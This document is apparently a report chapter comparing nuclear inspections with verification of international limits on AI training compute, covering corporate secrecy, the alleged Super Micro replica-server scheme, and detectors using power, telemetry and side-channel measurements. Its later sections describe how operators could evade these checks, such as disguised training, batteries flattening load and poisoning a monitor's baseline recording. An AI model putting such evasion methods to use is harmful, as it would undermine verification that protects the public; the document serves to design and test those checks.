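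By April the IAEA wanted to confirm that Iran had kept its promise to stop making centrifuge components. Three of the workshops it wanted to check belonged to the Defence Industries Organization, Iran's state arms manufacturer. The two sides could not agree on terms for those three, so the IAEA did no checks there. On 26 April it told Iran what it would need and said that it could not begin verification without Iran's agreement. They agreed on terms in late May, and inspectors had visited two of the three workshops by 1 June. Iran said that it had stopped production on 9 April, so its claim went unchecked at the defence workshops for about seven weeks.

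Iran had obvious reasons to be careful about visitors to an arms factory. But it had also told the Agency that a private company in Tehran made the rotors for its P-2 centrifuge, and by the end of May it had acknowledged that they came from a workshop on a defence site. The need for military secrecy may have been entirely real, but the same sites held some of the information the Agency was looking for. In June the Agency's Board acknowledged that inspectors had reached every location they asked for, but deplored that Iran's cooperation had not been as "full, timely and proactive" as it should have been, according to a later IAEA report (2004).

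### When a limit defeats the purpose of a visit

The amount of access inspectors get is a poor measure of how useful an inspection is. At Kalaye, inspectors saw every room in May 2003 but learned little without samples. At Resende, they saw much less of the centrifuges but could still check what they most needed to know.

Inspectors therefore have to decide what they need to find out before they negotiate limits. They can then test the proposed limits by supposing that the site is in violation and asking whether the visit would be likely to distinguish it from a compliant one. The ban on cameras in Iran passes this test when inspectors need to know whether dust contains uranium, but does much worse when they need to compare a workshop's layout with what they saw six months earlier.

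Inspectors also have to judge an operator's restrictions on access together. At a centrifuge plant, covers over the machines are tolerable if inspectors can measure the gas and sample nearby surfaces. But the operator might also have fair reasons to restrict sampling at one spot and to keep instruments away from certain pipes. An inspector who accepted all three restrictions could have no way to detect illegal enrichment in the hall.

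Delay can damage an inspection as much as a cover can. The 108-hour limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the two-hour limit at centrifuge plants prevent a host from using talks about terms to postpone access for long. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol sets no such limit, and at Iran's defence workshops weeks passed even though both sides eventually agreed.

Reasonable limits on inspection may also become unreasonable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to start, where possible, with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and to go further only as necessary. If inspectors at Resende had found particles enriched well above the declared level, the covers would have been much harder to justify, even though the bearings behind them would have been just as secret.

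### Whether inspectors leak or spy

Companies have reason to worry even about a well-run inspection. Inspectors need technical knowledge to do their work, and an expert can infer a lot from the size of a pipe or the arrangement of a room. Many inspectors will later work for governments or other companies. If a secret gets out, punishing the person responsible will not make it secret again. Compensation is also doubtful, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality, the treaty organisation is not liable for breaches by its own staff.

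These fears were important in the negotiations over biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and from 1995 to 2001 its members tried to agree on a protocol to create one. The draft required the new organisation to work in the least intrusive way and request only the information it needed. The American pharmaceutical industry still opposed routine visits, because a company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe it grows, and an inspector could carry that strain out of the building on a swab. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch violators.

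The failure of the protocol is good evidence that fear of leaks can stop an agreement, but it does not show how often inspectors would have leaked secrets, since they never made a visit. The United States objected to the protocol to protect its biodefence work as well as business secrets, and because it doubted that the inspections would succeed.

There is better evidence that governments will use inspectors to spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The target was a government, not a company, but most inspectorates depend to some degree on member states for staff and equipment, as UNSCOM did. The episode also gives a host a respectable reason to keep inspectors' electronics out of a building, as Iran did in January 2004.

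Inspectorates leak documents too. Reuters and the Los Angeles Times had the Agency's note about the cameras in Iran a day after it was dated. In the 1990s, according to Squassoni and Fite, European legislators leaked a memorandum by Bruno Pellaud, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, about his difficulties introducing new verification technology at Urenco's plants. IRNA (2014), the Iranian state news agency, reported that Iran, an interested party, complained in 2014 that an Agency report contained "numerous confidential technical details". The two documents that certainly leaked dealt with disputes over inspection, and neither is known to have revealed how to build a centrifuge.

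Insiders carried out the best-known thefts of centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan took European designs to Pakistan after working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in the 1970s, and Schaab had worked in the German industry. Employees are therefore a much better documented danger to these companies than inspectors, but employees also see far more, and there are many more of them. Inspectors may have revealed so little about centrifuges partly because owners never let them see inside the casings. If so, their record is good evidence that limited access is safe for a company, but weak evidence that full access would be.

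## What private AI facilities keep secret for ordinary business reasons

The owners of commercial centrifuge plants had one main secret, the machine inside the casing, and inspectors could learn most of what they needed from the pipes around it. An AI company has several secrets, and it keeps some of them on the computers an inspector would want to check. Nobody has yet seen how these companies would treat an inspector, but there is plenty of evidence that they hide a lot from competitors, neighbours and local governments. An inspector who treated secrecy alone as a warning sign would suspect much of the industry.

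### What an AI company has to protect

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, sometimes for months. Running the finished model for users is called inference. If states agreed to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, inspectors would need some of a company's secrets to detect a banned run, but not all of them.

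| What the company protects | Harm if it leaked | Does an inspector need it to detect a forbidden run? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it | Not to read or copy, though inspectors may need to confirm which run produced a model |
| Training methods and code | Competitors skip years of failed experiments | In part, because records of a run reveal something about the method |
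| Training data | Competitors copy the selection, and copyright owners may sue | Only if the agreement restricts data |
| Customers' data | The company breaks contracts and privacy law, and customers suffer | No, but it may be on the same machines |
| Chip layout and cluster design | Competitors learn how to build a faster or cheaper system | Yes, at least the number and type of chips and how they connect |
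| Physical security | Thieves and saboteurs learn where the weak points are | Entrances and loading bays, but not alarms or guard rotas |

The weights are usually the most valuable item, and inspectors have little need to read them. The number of chips is much less sensitive and is sometimes almost enough to settle a case. Suppose the limit were 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 a second at a precision often used for training. A site with 1,000 of them would need more than three years at full speed to reach the limit. A site with 100,000 could reach it in about twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40%. At the larger site, inspectors would also need records of how long each job ran and how many chips it used, to find out what the chips had been doing. A competitor could learn something from those records about how the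 company trains its models.

A broader agreement would expose more company information to inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking compliance with rules on models, data and code while keeping corporate secrets, state secrets and personal data confidential. If states banned training on certain kinds of data, for instance, a company could no longer say that its training data was irrelevant to the inspection.

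Cluster design is the most awkward item in the table, because inspectors need part of it and it is clearly worth stealing. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury considered the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking more than 100 Google documents on AI supercomputer technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers said there was no evidence he had meant to use them for the startup or the Chinese government. Ding was an employee, as Schaab had been in the German centrifuge industry, so the case is better evidence that the information is valuable than that inspectors would leak it.

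Companies may also hide things for reasons they would rather not give. A developer that trained its model on copyrighted books might call its data a trade secret when it mainly fears a lawsuit. Its stated reason would be incomplete, but it would not be hiding a forbidden training run. The critics had a similar theory about Brazil's centrifuges, that the screens hid an embarrassing purchase rather than bomb material.

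Many data centres serve banks, hospitals and government offices as well as AI developers, so inspecting them could expose other customers' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many ways of checking an agreement require substantial access to data centres. It recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less. This is sensible for new sites but would not help with existing buildings where customers share halls.

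### Shell companies, code names and non-disclosure agreements

Companies often start keeping a data centre project secret before they own the land. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes how three men offered a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but would not give his own name, the company's name or the type of development. He produced a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information confidential, which the doctor refused to sign. Five months later, local officials said publicly that a data centre developer was considering the county.

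This was not unusual. NBC News, where Kainz's report appeared, reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Such companies do little business of their own and can hide who is behind a project.

The best count comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data centre. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) gives the same figures as a count of projects, but the survey counted localities, so a county with ten projects and one NDA counts only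 once. Bonds thinks the true number of agreements is higher, since some may be worded so that officials need not treat them as public records. The survey covers all types of data centre, not just those for AI, but it's good evidence that NDAs are normal in the largest American data centre market.

Quartz (2026), citing the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reports that Google used two Delaware companies, Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, as fronts for projects in Arkansas. The same man managed both, and Willowbend applied for permits without naming Google in the public filings. In Arizona, Amazon's cloud business was behind "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion proposal near Tucson that became public through a leak. Pima County had signed an NDA, and Tucson's leaders, whose utilities would have supplied the water and power, said they learned little until late in the process. One county supervisor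 said he did not realise the NDA covered him until the developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it. An inspector who asked city officials about such a site could therefore learn nothing from them, even if they answered honestly and county officials had the information.

Louisiana officials signed NDAs for "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", code names for a campus that the developer Applied Digital now calls Delta Forge 1. Some of these NDAs date from December 2024, but the state did not announce the project until May 2026. Journalists found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, for business projects of all kinds. Type Investigations (2026) reported that Meta also made everyone in the talks over its Hyperion data centre sign the company's own agreement.

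Companies usually hide their identity when buying land to save money, since a seller who learns that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies will ask for more. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used dummy corporations to buy 27,443 acres in Florida at an average of $182 an acre, and Quartz reports that local land prices rose by more than 1,000% once people knew who the buyer was. Developers also fear that a competitor will bid for the same site. According to Michigan Public, Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, told NPR that news of a new campus could move his publicly traded company's share price, and that an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules.

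These reasons are real, but they do not make NDAs necessary. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, is getting a $10 billion data centre without NDAs. The parish posted the signed deal and the agreements on power and water on its website. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments but keep them for private land purchases, according to Quartz. So companies that insist on NDAs with local officials may be doing so out of habit or to avoid opposition, rather than to protect a secret.

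Some of this secrecy covers facts that inspectors would want, such as water and power use, which give a rough idea of how much computing a site can do. When a local newspaper asked for the water contracts for a site Google bought in Virginia, the water authority blacked out how much water the data centre would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). Other records can still reveal these facts. In Mason County, where officials would not name the developer, an electricity cooperative's filings showed that a new customer wanted power for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031.

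A code name hides a project without saying anything false about it, but some developments come closer to a cover claim. Kathryn Hoffman, who runs an environmental group that has sued a Minnesota town over a data centre, told NBC News that cities' environmental reviews often avoid the words "data center" and use a process meant for smaller developments, such as an office park. She is a party to the dispute, and a vague description is not necessarily false. But if she is right, a reader of the public file could mistake a lawful data centre for something else.

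Nearly all of this secrecy is meant to keep information from the public, landowners and competitors. Officials who sign NDAs usually learn more than they would otherwise, and Louisiana's economic development secretary defends the practice on those grounds. Companies that share plans with a county under an NDA have therefore already accepted a weak form of managed access, though the county checks much less than an inspector would.

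### When a company is private only in name

A company is nominally private if it is registered and presents itself as an independent business but a government controls what it does. Kalaye was reportedly registered as a watchmaker and belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation. A government could control an AI company just as firmly without owning any of it.

A state could control an AI company by lending it the money for its chips and deciding when the loan falls due. It could be the company's only large customer and set its work through military contracts. Or it could choose the staff, by placing officers in senior jobs or deciding who gets a security clearance. None of these links proves that the company is a front, because many ordinary technology companies sell to armed forces or take subsidies, and the government may be one of thousands of customers. Control is more likely when the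 company could not survive without the state and cannot refuse its instructions.

A real business leaves records that are tedious to invent. Ownership records should lead to people or funds that can explain where their money came from. A company that rents out computing should have real customers, invoices that match their bank payments, and usage records that match the invoices. Its power contract should roughly fit the size of the business it describes. A company's accounts would contradict its claim to serve hundreds of small firms if one ministry paid for 95% of its computing.

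A chip-smuggling prosecution in Texas shows what can be learned from such records. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice. The company, which Hsu founded in 2014, was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A prosecutor said the company had virtually no assets and had received more than $50 million by wire from companies and people tied to China, KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported. Prosecutors would not speculate on whether a government was involved, so the case is evidence of a front company but not of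 state control.

Google's front companies in Arkansas would have failed some of the same tests. They too had names unfamiliar to the public and acted for a much larger company. An inspector who finds a shell company knows only that someone else is behind it, and has to trace its funding to find out who.

Identifying a company's owners from public records is becoming harder. In Delaware and Nevada, people can form a company without naming its owners. A 2021 law would have made most American companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury removed the requirement for domestic companies. An inspector would therefore often depend on documents from the company itself, and would need bank or tax records to check them.

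Proof of a real business does not rule out deception either. In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and making false statements to banks and US officials, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The jury acquitted it of racketeering, and Huawei said it would appeal. Huawei has more than 200,000 employees and sells around the world, so it could easily show that it was a real business, but that would not have shown an investigator whether those statements were true.

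### What an AI site could claim to be

A company hiding a forbidden training run could describe its building as a data centre and lie only about what the computers were doing. It would not need an unrelated cover business like Kalaye Electric's supposed watchmaking. Two descriptions would be especially convincing because many sites can truthfully give them.

A company hiding a training run could say it was a cloud host that rented chips to customers. That would explain its large number of AI chips, its heavy power use and its refusal to discuss what the machines were doing. The claim could also be partly true, as Iran's description of the laser laboratory at Lashkar Ab'ad was. The company might rent out 70% of its chips and use the other 30% for the secret training run. If an inspector phoned its customers, they would confirm that they were happy with the service.

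A company could also say that it only ran finished models for users. The same chips can usually do both training and inference, so inspecting the hardware may not disprove this. Modern training also includes long periods in which a model generates answers and a program scores them, and for much of that time the computers are doing inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that checking every use of a particular model for inference would be difficult and would probably require substantial access. This difficulty matters if states restrict how companies use models as well as how they train them.

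Cryptocurrency mining is a weaker cover because an inspector could disprove it by looking inside a rack. A mining site can look much like an AI data centre from outside, with plain sheds, large fans and a heavy power line, but most Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only one kind of calculation and can't train an AI model. A company could more believably claim that its site used to mine cryptocurrency. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started out in cryptocurrency mining. A company that had made the same change secretly could still have its old permits, and its neighbours might honestly tell an inspector that it mined cryptocurrency.

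Sometimes the host does not know what its customers are running. In a colocation centre, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own locked cabinets of computers, so the owner may never have seen a tenant's software. A cloud company owns the computers, but it may have promised not to look at customers' work, and encryption can prevent it from looking. The customer may also be a reseller whose users are unknown to the host.

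To bill its customers, a host has to know how much power each tenant draws, and a cloud company also has to know how many chips each customer rented and for how long. A host can therefore honestly say it doesn't know what a tenant is training, but a cloud company's claim not to know how many chips a customer uses would be very hard to believe. A colocation owner could more reasonably say it doesn't know either. The inspector would have to ask the tenant for whatever the host doesn't know, and the company that signed the lease may be a shell.

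### Dummy servers at a warehouse in Southeast Asia

American prosecutors say that smugglers have already built fake AI hardware to deceive inspectors. In March 2026, the Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that it had charged three people over servers sent to China without the required US export licence. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

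Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, bought servers for about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. A shipping company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. When Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The Justice Department published photographs of replicas that it says were in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025.

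The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce that December. According to prosecutors, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported that Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it deceived the inspectors.

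The alleged deception went beyond the replicas. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Chang allegedly worked with Company-1 to manage access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. If this is true, a co-founder and a manager worked against their own company's compliance staff, who had put shipments on hold. Inspectors may therefore deal with staff who don't know what others at their company are hiding.

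On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea makes the core of the story much more credible but does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang.

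The replicas would have worked best against someone who only counted boxes and read serial numbers, since switching a few on would likely have exposed them. The storage story was also odd, because AI chips lose value quickly and a genuine buyer would want them earning money in a data centre. Servers of this kind cost very roughly $300,000 to $500,000 each, so $2.5 billion would buy between 5,000 and 8,000 of them, and running them all would take roughly 70 to 80 megawatts.

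The auditors in this case checked where the servers were, but not what they were computing. An AI inspectorate would have to check both, because servers missing from a warehouse could be training a model at an undeclared site, just as the UF6 missing from Iran's cylinders had gone into the centrifuges at Kalaye.

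## How an AI facility's account can be checked without exposing its secrets

Uranium dust remained at Kalaye after Iran removed the centrifuges and rebuilt the site. Chips draw power and give off heat during a training run, but once it ends they start the next job, and no similar trace stays in the building. The remaining evidence is mostly data, such as the model's weights, copies saved during training, job schedules, bills and system logs. The operator controls nearly all of this data, and files are much easier to delete than uranium dust is to remove.

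Companies outside the facility hold some of the evidence. The electricity company has meter readings, and the chip seller has invoices. These records can show how much computing the site was able to do, but rarely what it computed.

Delay would therefore hurt an AI inspector more than it hurt the Agency. Samples from Kalaye were still useful about 24 weeks after the first request, whereas an operator could wipe its logs in an afternoon. Many computer systems also delete old logs automatically, so evidence can disappear even when nobody is hiding anything. An agreement would need to require the operator to preserve its records from the day of the request, before negotiations over access begin. The records could stay on the company's premises, so inspectors would learn no secrets at this stage.

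A US court imposed a similar duty on OpenAI in May 2025, when a magistrate judge in a copyright suit brought by newspapers ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep conversations its users had asked it to erase. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Keeping records reduces users' privacy even if nobody reads them, so an inspectorate should specify which records it needs and for how long.

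### From early proposals to measurements

Researchers have proposed many technical checks for AI sites, and began to publish measured error rates for some of them in 2026.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design with three parts. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. And governments would track chip sales so nobody could gather large numbers of chips in secret. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them.

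According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors have to confirm that the work an operator declares matches what it ran, and rule out undeclared work at both known and unknown data centres. The paper proposed six largely independent methods. Three are technical and use features inside chips, devices on the network, or physical sensors. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper warned that operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

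*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) explores several possible agreements and how to verify them, and treats secrecy as a central concern. Harack and Trager's group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. No single check achieves that, so inspectors would probably begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if a question remained.

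| Check | What the inspector collects | What it can show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Pictures of buildings, cooling equipment and heat | A large site exists and is running | Very little that a neighbour could not see |
| Power and cooling | Meter readings | Roughly how much computing the site could do | How busy the business is |
| Chip count | Serial numbers, sales records and test results | How many chips are present and of what type | The size of the cluster |
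| Network | Cable layout and a record of traffic | Whether chips could train together, and what entered or left | Cluster design, and customers' data if the record includes content |
| Sensors at the chip | Electric current or the chip's own readings | Whether a chip is probably training | Possibly details of the model |
| Signed logs and hashes | Short fingerprints of records | Whether the operator has changed a record since | Almost nothing until someone opens the record |
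| Re-running sampled work | Inputs, weights and software settings | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Weights and customers' data, unless a protected machine does the work |
| Secure room or protected hardware | Full records, read where they are | Most questions about declared work | A great deal to the reviewers, but little to anyone else |

### What a site could do on its power supply

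Commercial satellites can photograph an AI site's buildings, electrical substation and rows of cooling units, and a series of images shows when each appeared. Thermal images can show whether the site is giving off heat. The technology is mature and doesn't require the owner's permission. But analysts can't reliably distinguish an AI data centre from a Bitcoin mine or an ordinary data centre in these images, and a smaller site could go unnoticed inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

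A power reading is more informative because it limits how many chips can be running. Suppose a site draws 20 MW. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the other processors, the networking and the cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.4 kW. The site can then run about 14,000 such chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% use, they could do this much in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

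14,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

This site would need about 200 days to reach a limit of 10^26 operations.

The answer depends on the chip. Nvidia rates its newer B200 at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision, and each one needs about 2 kW, including its share of the power used by the rest of the facility. The same 20 MW could power 10,000 of them, allowing about 7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, some 60% more. The answer also depends on the number format. Nvidia's older A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but 624 trillion on 8-bit ones, so an agreement would have to define which operations count.

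These figures show only what the site could have done. A site that served millions of users for 90 days might draw the same power as one that trained a forbidden model. The calculation is most useful for clearing a site. If a building draws 1 MW, its owner cannot complete a 10^26-operation training run there within a few months, so inspectors need not ask to see anything more sensitive.

Cooling gives a second estimate of power use, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Inspectors could compare the flow and temperature of the cooling water with the power reading. If the two differed widely, the site might have a second power supply or a faulty meter.

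An operator might also declare its work and ask inspectors to confirm from the power reading that it did nothing else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing such a check could miss, even with a perfect meter. The check could miss computing because the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers the chip multiplies, their format, where the chip stores them, and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these.

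Suppose one declared operation could honestly cost anywhere from 2 to 3 units of energy. An operator declares 100 operations and does them at 2 units each, using 200 units in all. The inspector has to accept any total up to 300, because an honest operator might have used that much. If hidden operations cost 1 unit each, the spare 100 units will pay for 100 of them. In general:

largest hidden work = [(highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation

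The overhead term covers things like fans and idle chips, which the operator could turn down to free more energy. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the true maximum is the lower of the energy and time limits.

The researchers measured this energy use on A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the period in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule the researchers designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. The ceiling fell to 0.059 when they assumed much more access, including the right to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions.

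At full speed, the 14,000 H100s in the example could do about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the A100 fractions also applied to H100s, inspectors with only power readings could miss about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, as much as the site would do in the whole 90 days at a normal rate. With the extra access, they could miss no more than about 6.5 × 10^24. Total energy is therefore a weak check on an operator trying to cheat, unless inspectors can also test the declared work.

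### The rhythm of training in a power reading

The pattern of a site's power use also depends on what its chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate for a moment and then exchange results, which takes less power. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with it. Power use is less regular when the chips serve many users at once, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

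*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, it recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Electricity companies usually bill large customers from readings many minutes apart, so inspectors would need to install their own meter.

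With a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers therefore also tested a method that gathers evidence over time and raises an alarm only when there is enough of it. They set it to wrongly flag about one honest site in a thousand.

They then tried eight ways of disguising training. The detector still worked well against nearly all of them. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the longer test still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In an experiment with a tiny model, the operator also needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model with this disguise. That would nearly double the cost of a long run, although the penalty may be different for a large model.

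The data came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre. Companies rarely publish detailed power data, and the researchers had to design the inference part of their model themselves. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. They expect some lawful work, such as processing a large batch of documents in a steady cycle, to set it off anyway.

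A battery between the meter and the chips could also hide the training cycle by charging and discharging in time with it, so that the meter recorded a flat load. A company could have a good reason to install one, because grid operators already worry about the swings in load that training causes. Inspectors should not treat the purchase as a sign of guilt, but they could reasonably ask to place a second meter on the chips' side of the battery or on the battery itself.

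Even if a detector finds that a facility is training a model, the training may not be a violation. Most proposals would allow small training runs, and the pattern alone does not reliably show how large a run is.

### Counting chips and watching the network

Inspectors can compare the serial numbers of the chips in the racks with sales and customs records. If a company bought 14,000 chips and the building holds 9,000, the company has to explain where the other 5,000 are. This comparison reveals the size of the cluster but nothing about the models.

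Inspectors need to check more than labels, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest. They should pick servers at random and have them run a short calculation that only a working chip of the right type could finish in time. If 10% of the servers were replicas, a random test of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were replicas, the chance would fall to about 40%, and inspectors would need to test about 300 servers to raise it to 95%. The inspectors have to choose the servers themselves and start the test before anyone can move working machines into place.

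Counting the chips at one site won't reveal a second one. To find it, inspectors need records of where chips went after the factory sold them, which is why Shavit included the supply chain in his design. Researchers are also studying registers of AI chips and ways to confirm a chip's location. A new register would start out incomplete, because companies already own many chips that nobody has tracked from the beginning.

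The network may show whether a group of chips could have trained a large model together. Training across thousands of chips needs very fast links between them, so a hall with slow connections would be poorly suited to it. Inspectors can check the cables by eye and need only a rough plan of the layout. Companies also use fast links to run large finished models, so finding them is weak evidence of training. The absence of fast links is fairly good evidence against a very large training run, as long as inspectors can return unannounced, because staff can move cables after a visit.

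Inspectors could learn more by recording a data centre's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device between the data centre and the outside world. Taps would capture everything that passes through, so that inspectors could later check it against what the operator had declared. This resembles weighing the uranium cylinders that enter and leave an enrichment plant, but data is harder to account for, because an operator could have loaded the training data before the gateway was installed or could carry the finished model's weights out on a drive.

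The gateway exists only as a design. Both sides would also need to trust that it keeps a complete record for the inspectors and doesn't send the company's data anywhere else. Taps on the links between the chips could show much more about the computation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Telling training from inference at the chip

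When a company says it runs only finished models, it is making a claim about what its chips are doing. Small experiments have tested whether sensors could confirm such a claim, and they provide the best measurements so far.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. A program trained on these recordings distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If a site had 14,000 chips and none were training, testing each chip once would flag more than 400 of them, so a single alarm would be very weak evidence of hidden training.

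They also tested 20 types of disguise, each time training the program on the others and checking whether it recognised the one left out. It still did well on most, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest. The larger weakness is that the operator's own software reports the readings. An operator could invent them, or replay a recording of innocent work. The method needs chips that prevent this, which Rahman and Tajdari assume exist.

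An inspector could identify a chip's work without relying on the operator's software by clamping a sensor around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this on one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), taking ten million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the data used to build it. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in power use when the chip updated the model's weights.

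Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three but not that one. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises. For the fourth, it detected training between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

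Both methods need examples of training, and a cheater may invent a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current while a chip did only the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. When he hid 188 short periods of training among the declared work, the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

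The weak point is the original recording, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's hardware. If they forget to record one type of declared work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, which are a nuisance but make the mistake obvious. The monitor may raise no alarm about hidden training, however, if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of declared work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely.

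Inspectors can run known training and check that the monitor raises an alarm. This would have exposed one of the silent failures Kimpson studied, in which the monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training. But it would not have exposed the failure with the 18 stretches, in which the monitor still detected ordinary training and missed only the hidden training. The recording session therefore needs as much protection as the monitoring that follows. Inspectors could choose when the session takes place, bring their own copy of the software and restart the machines first.

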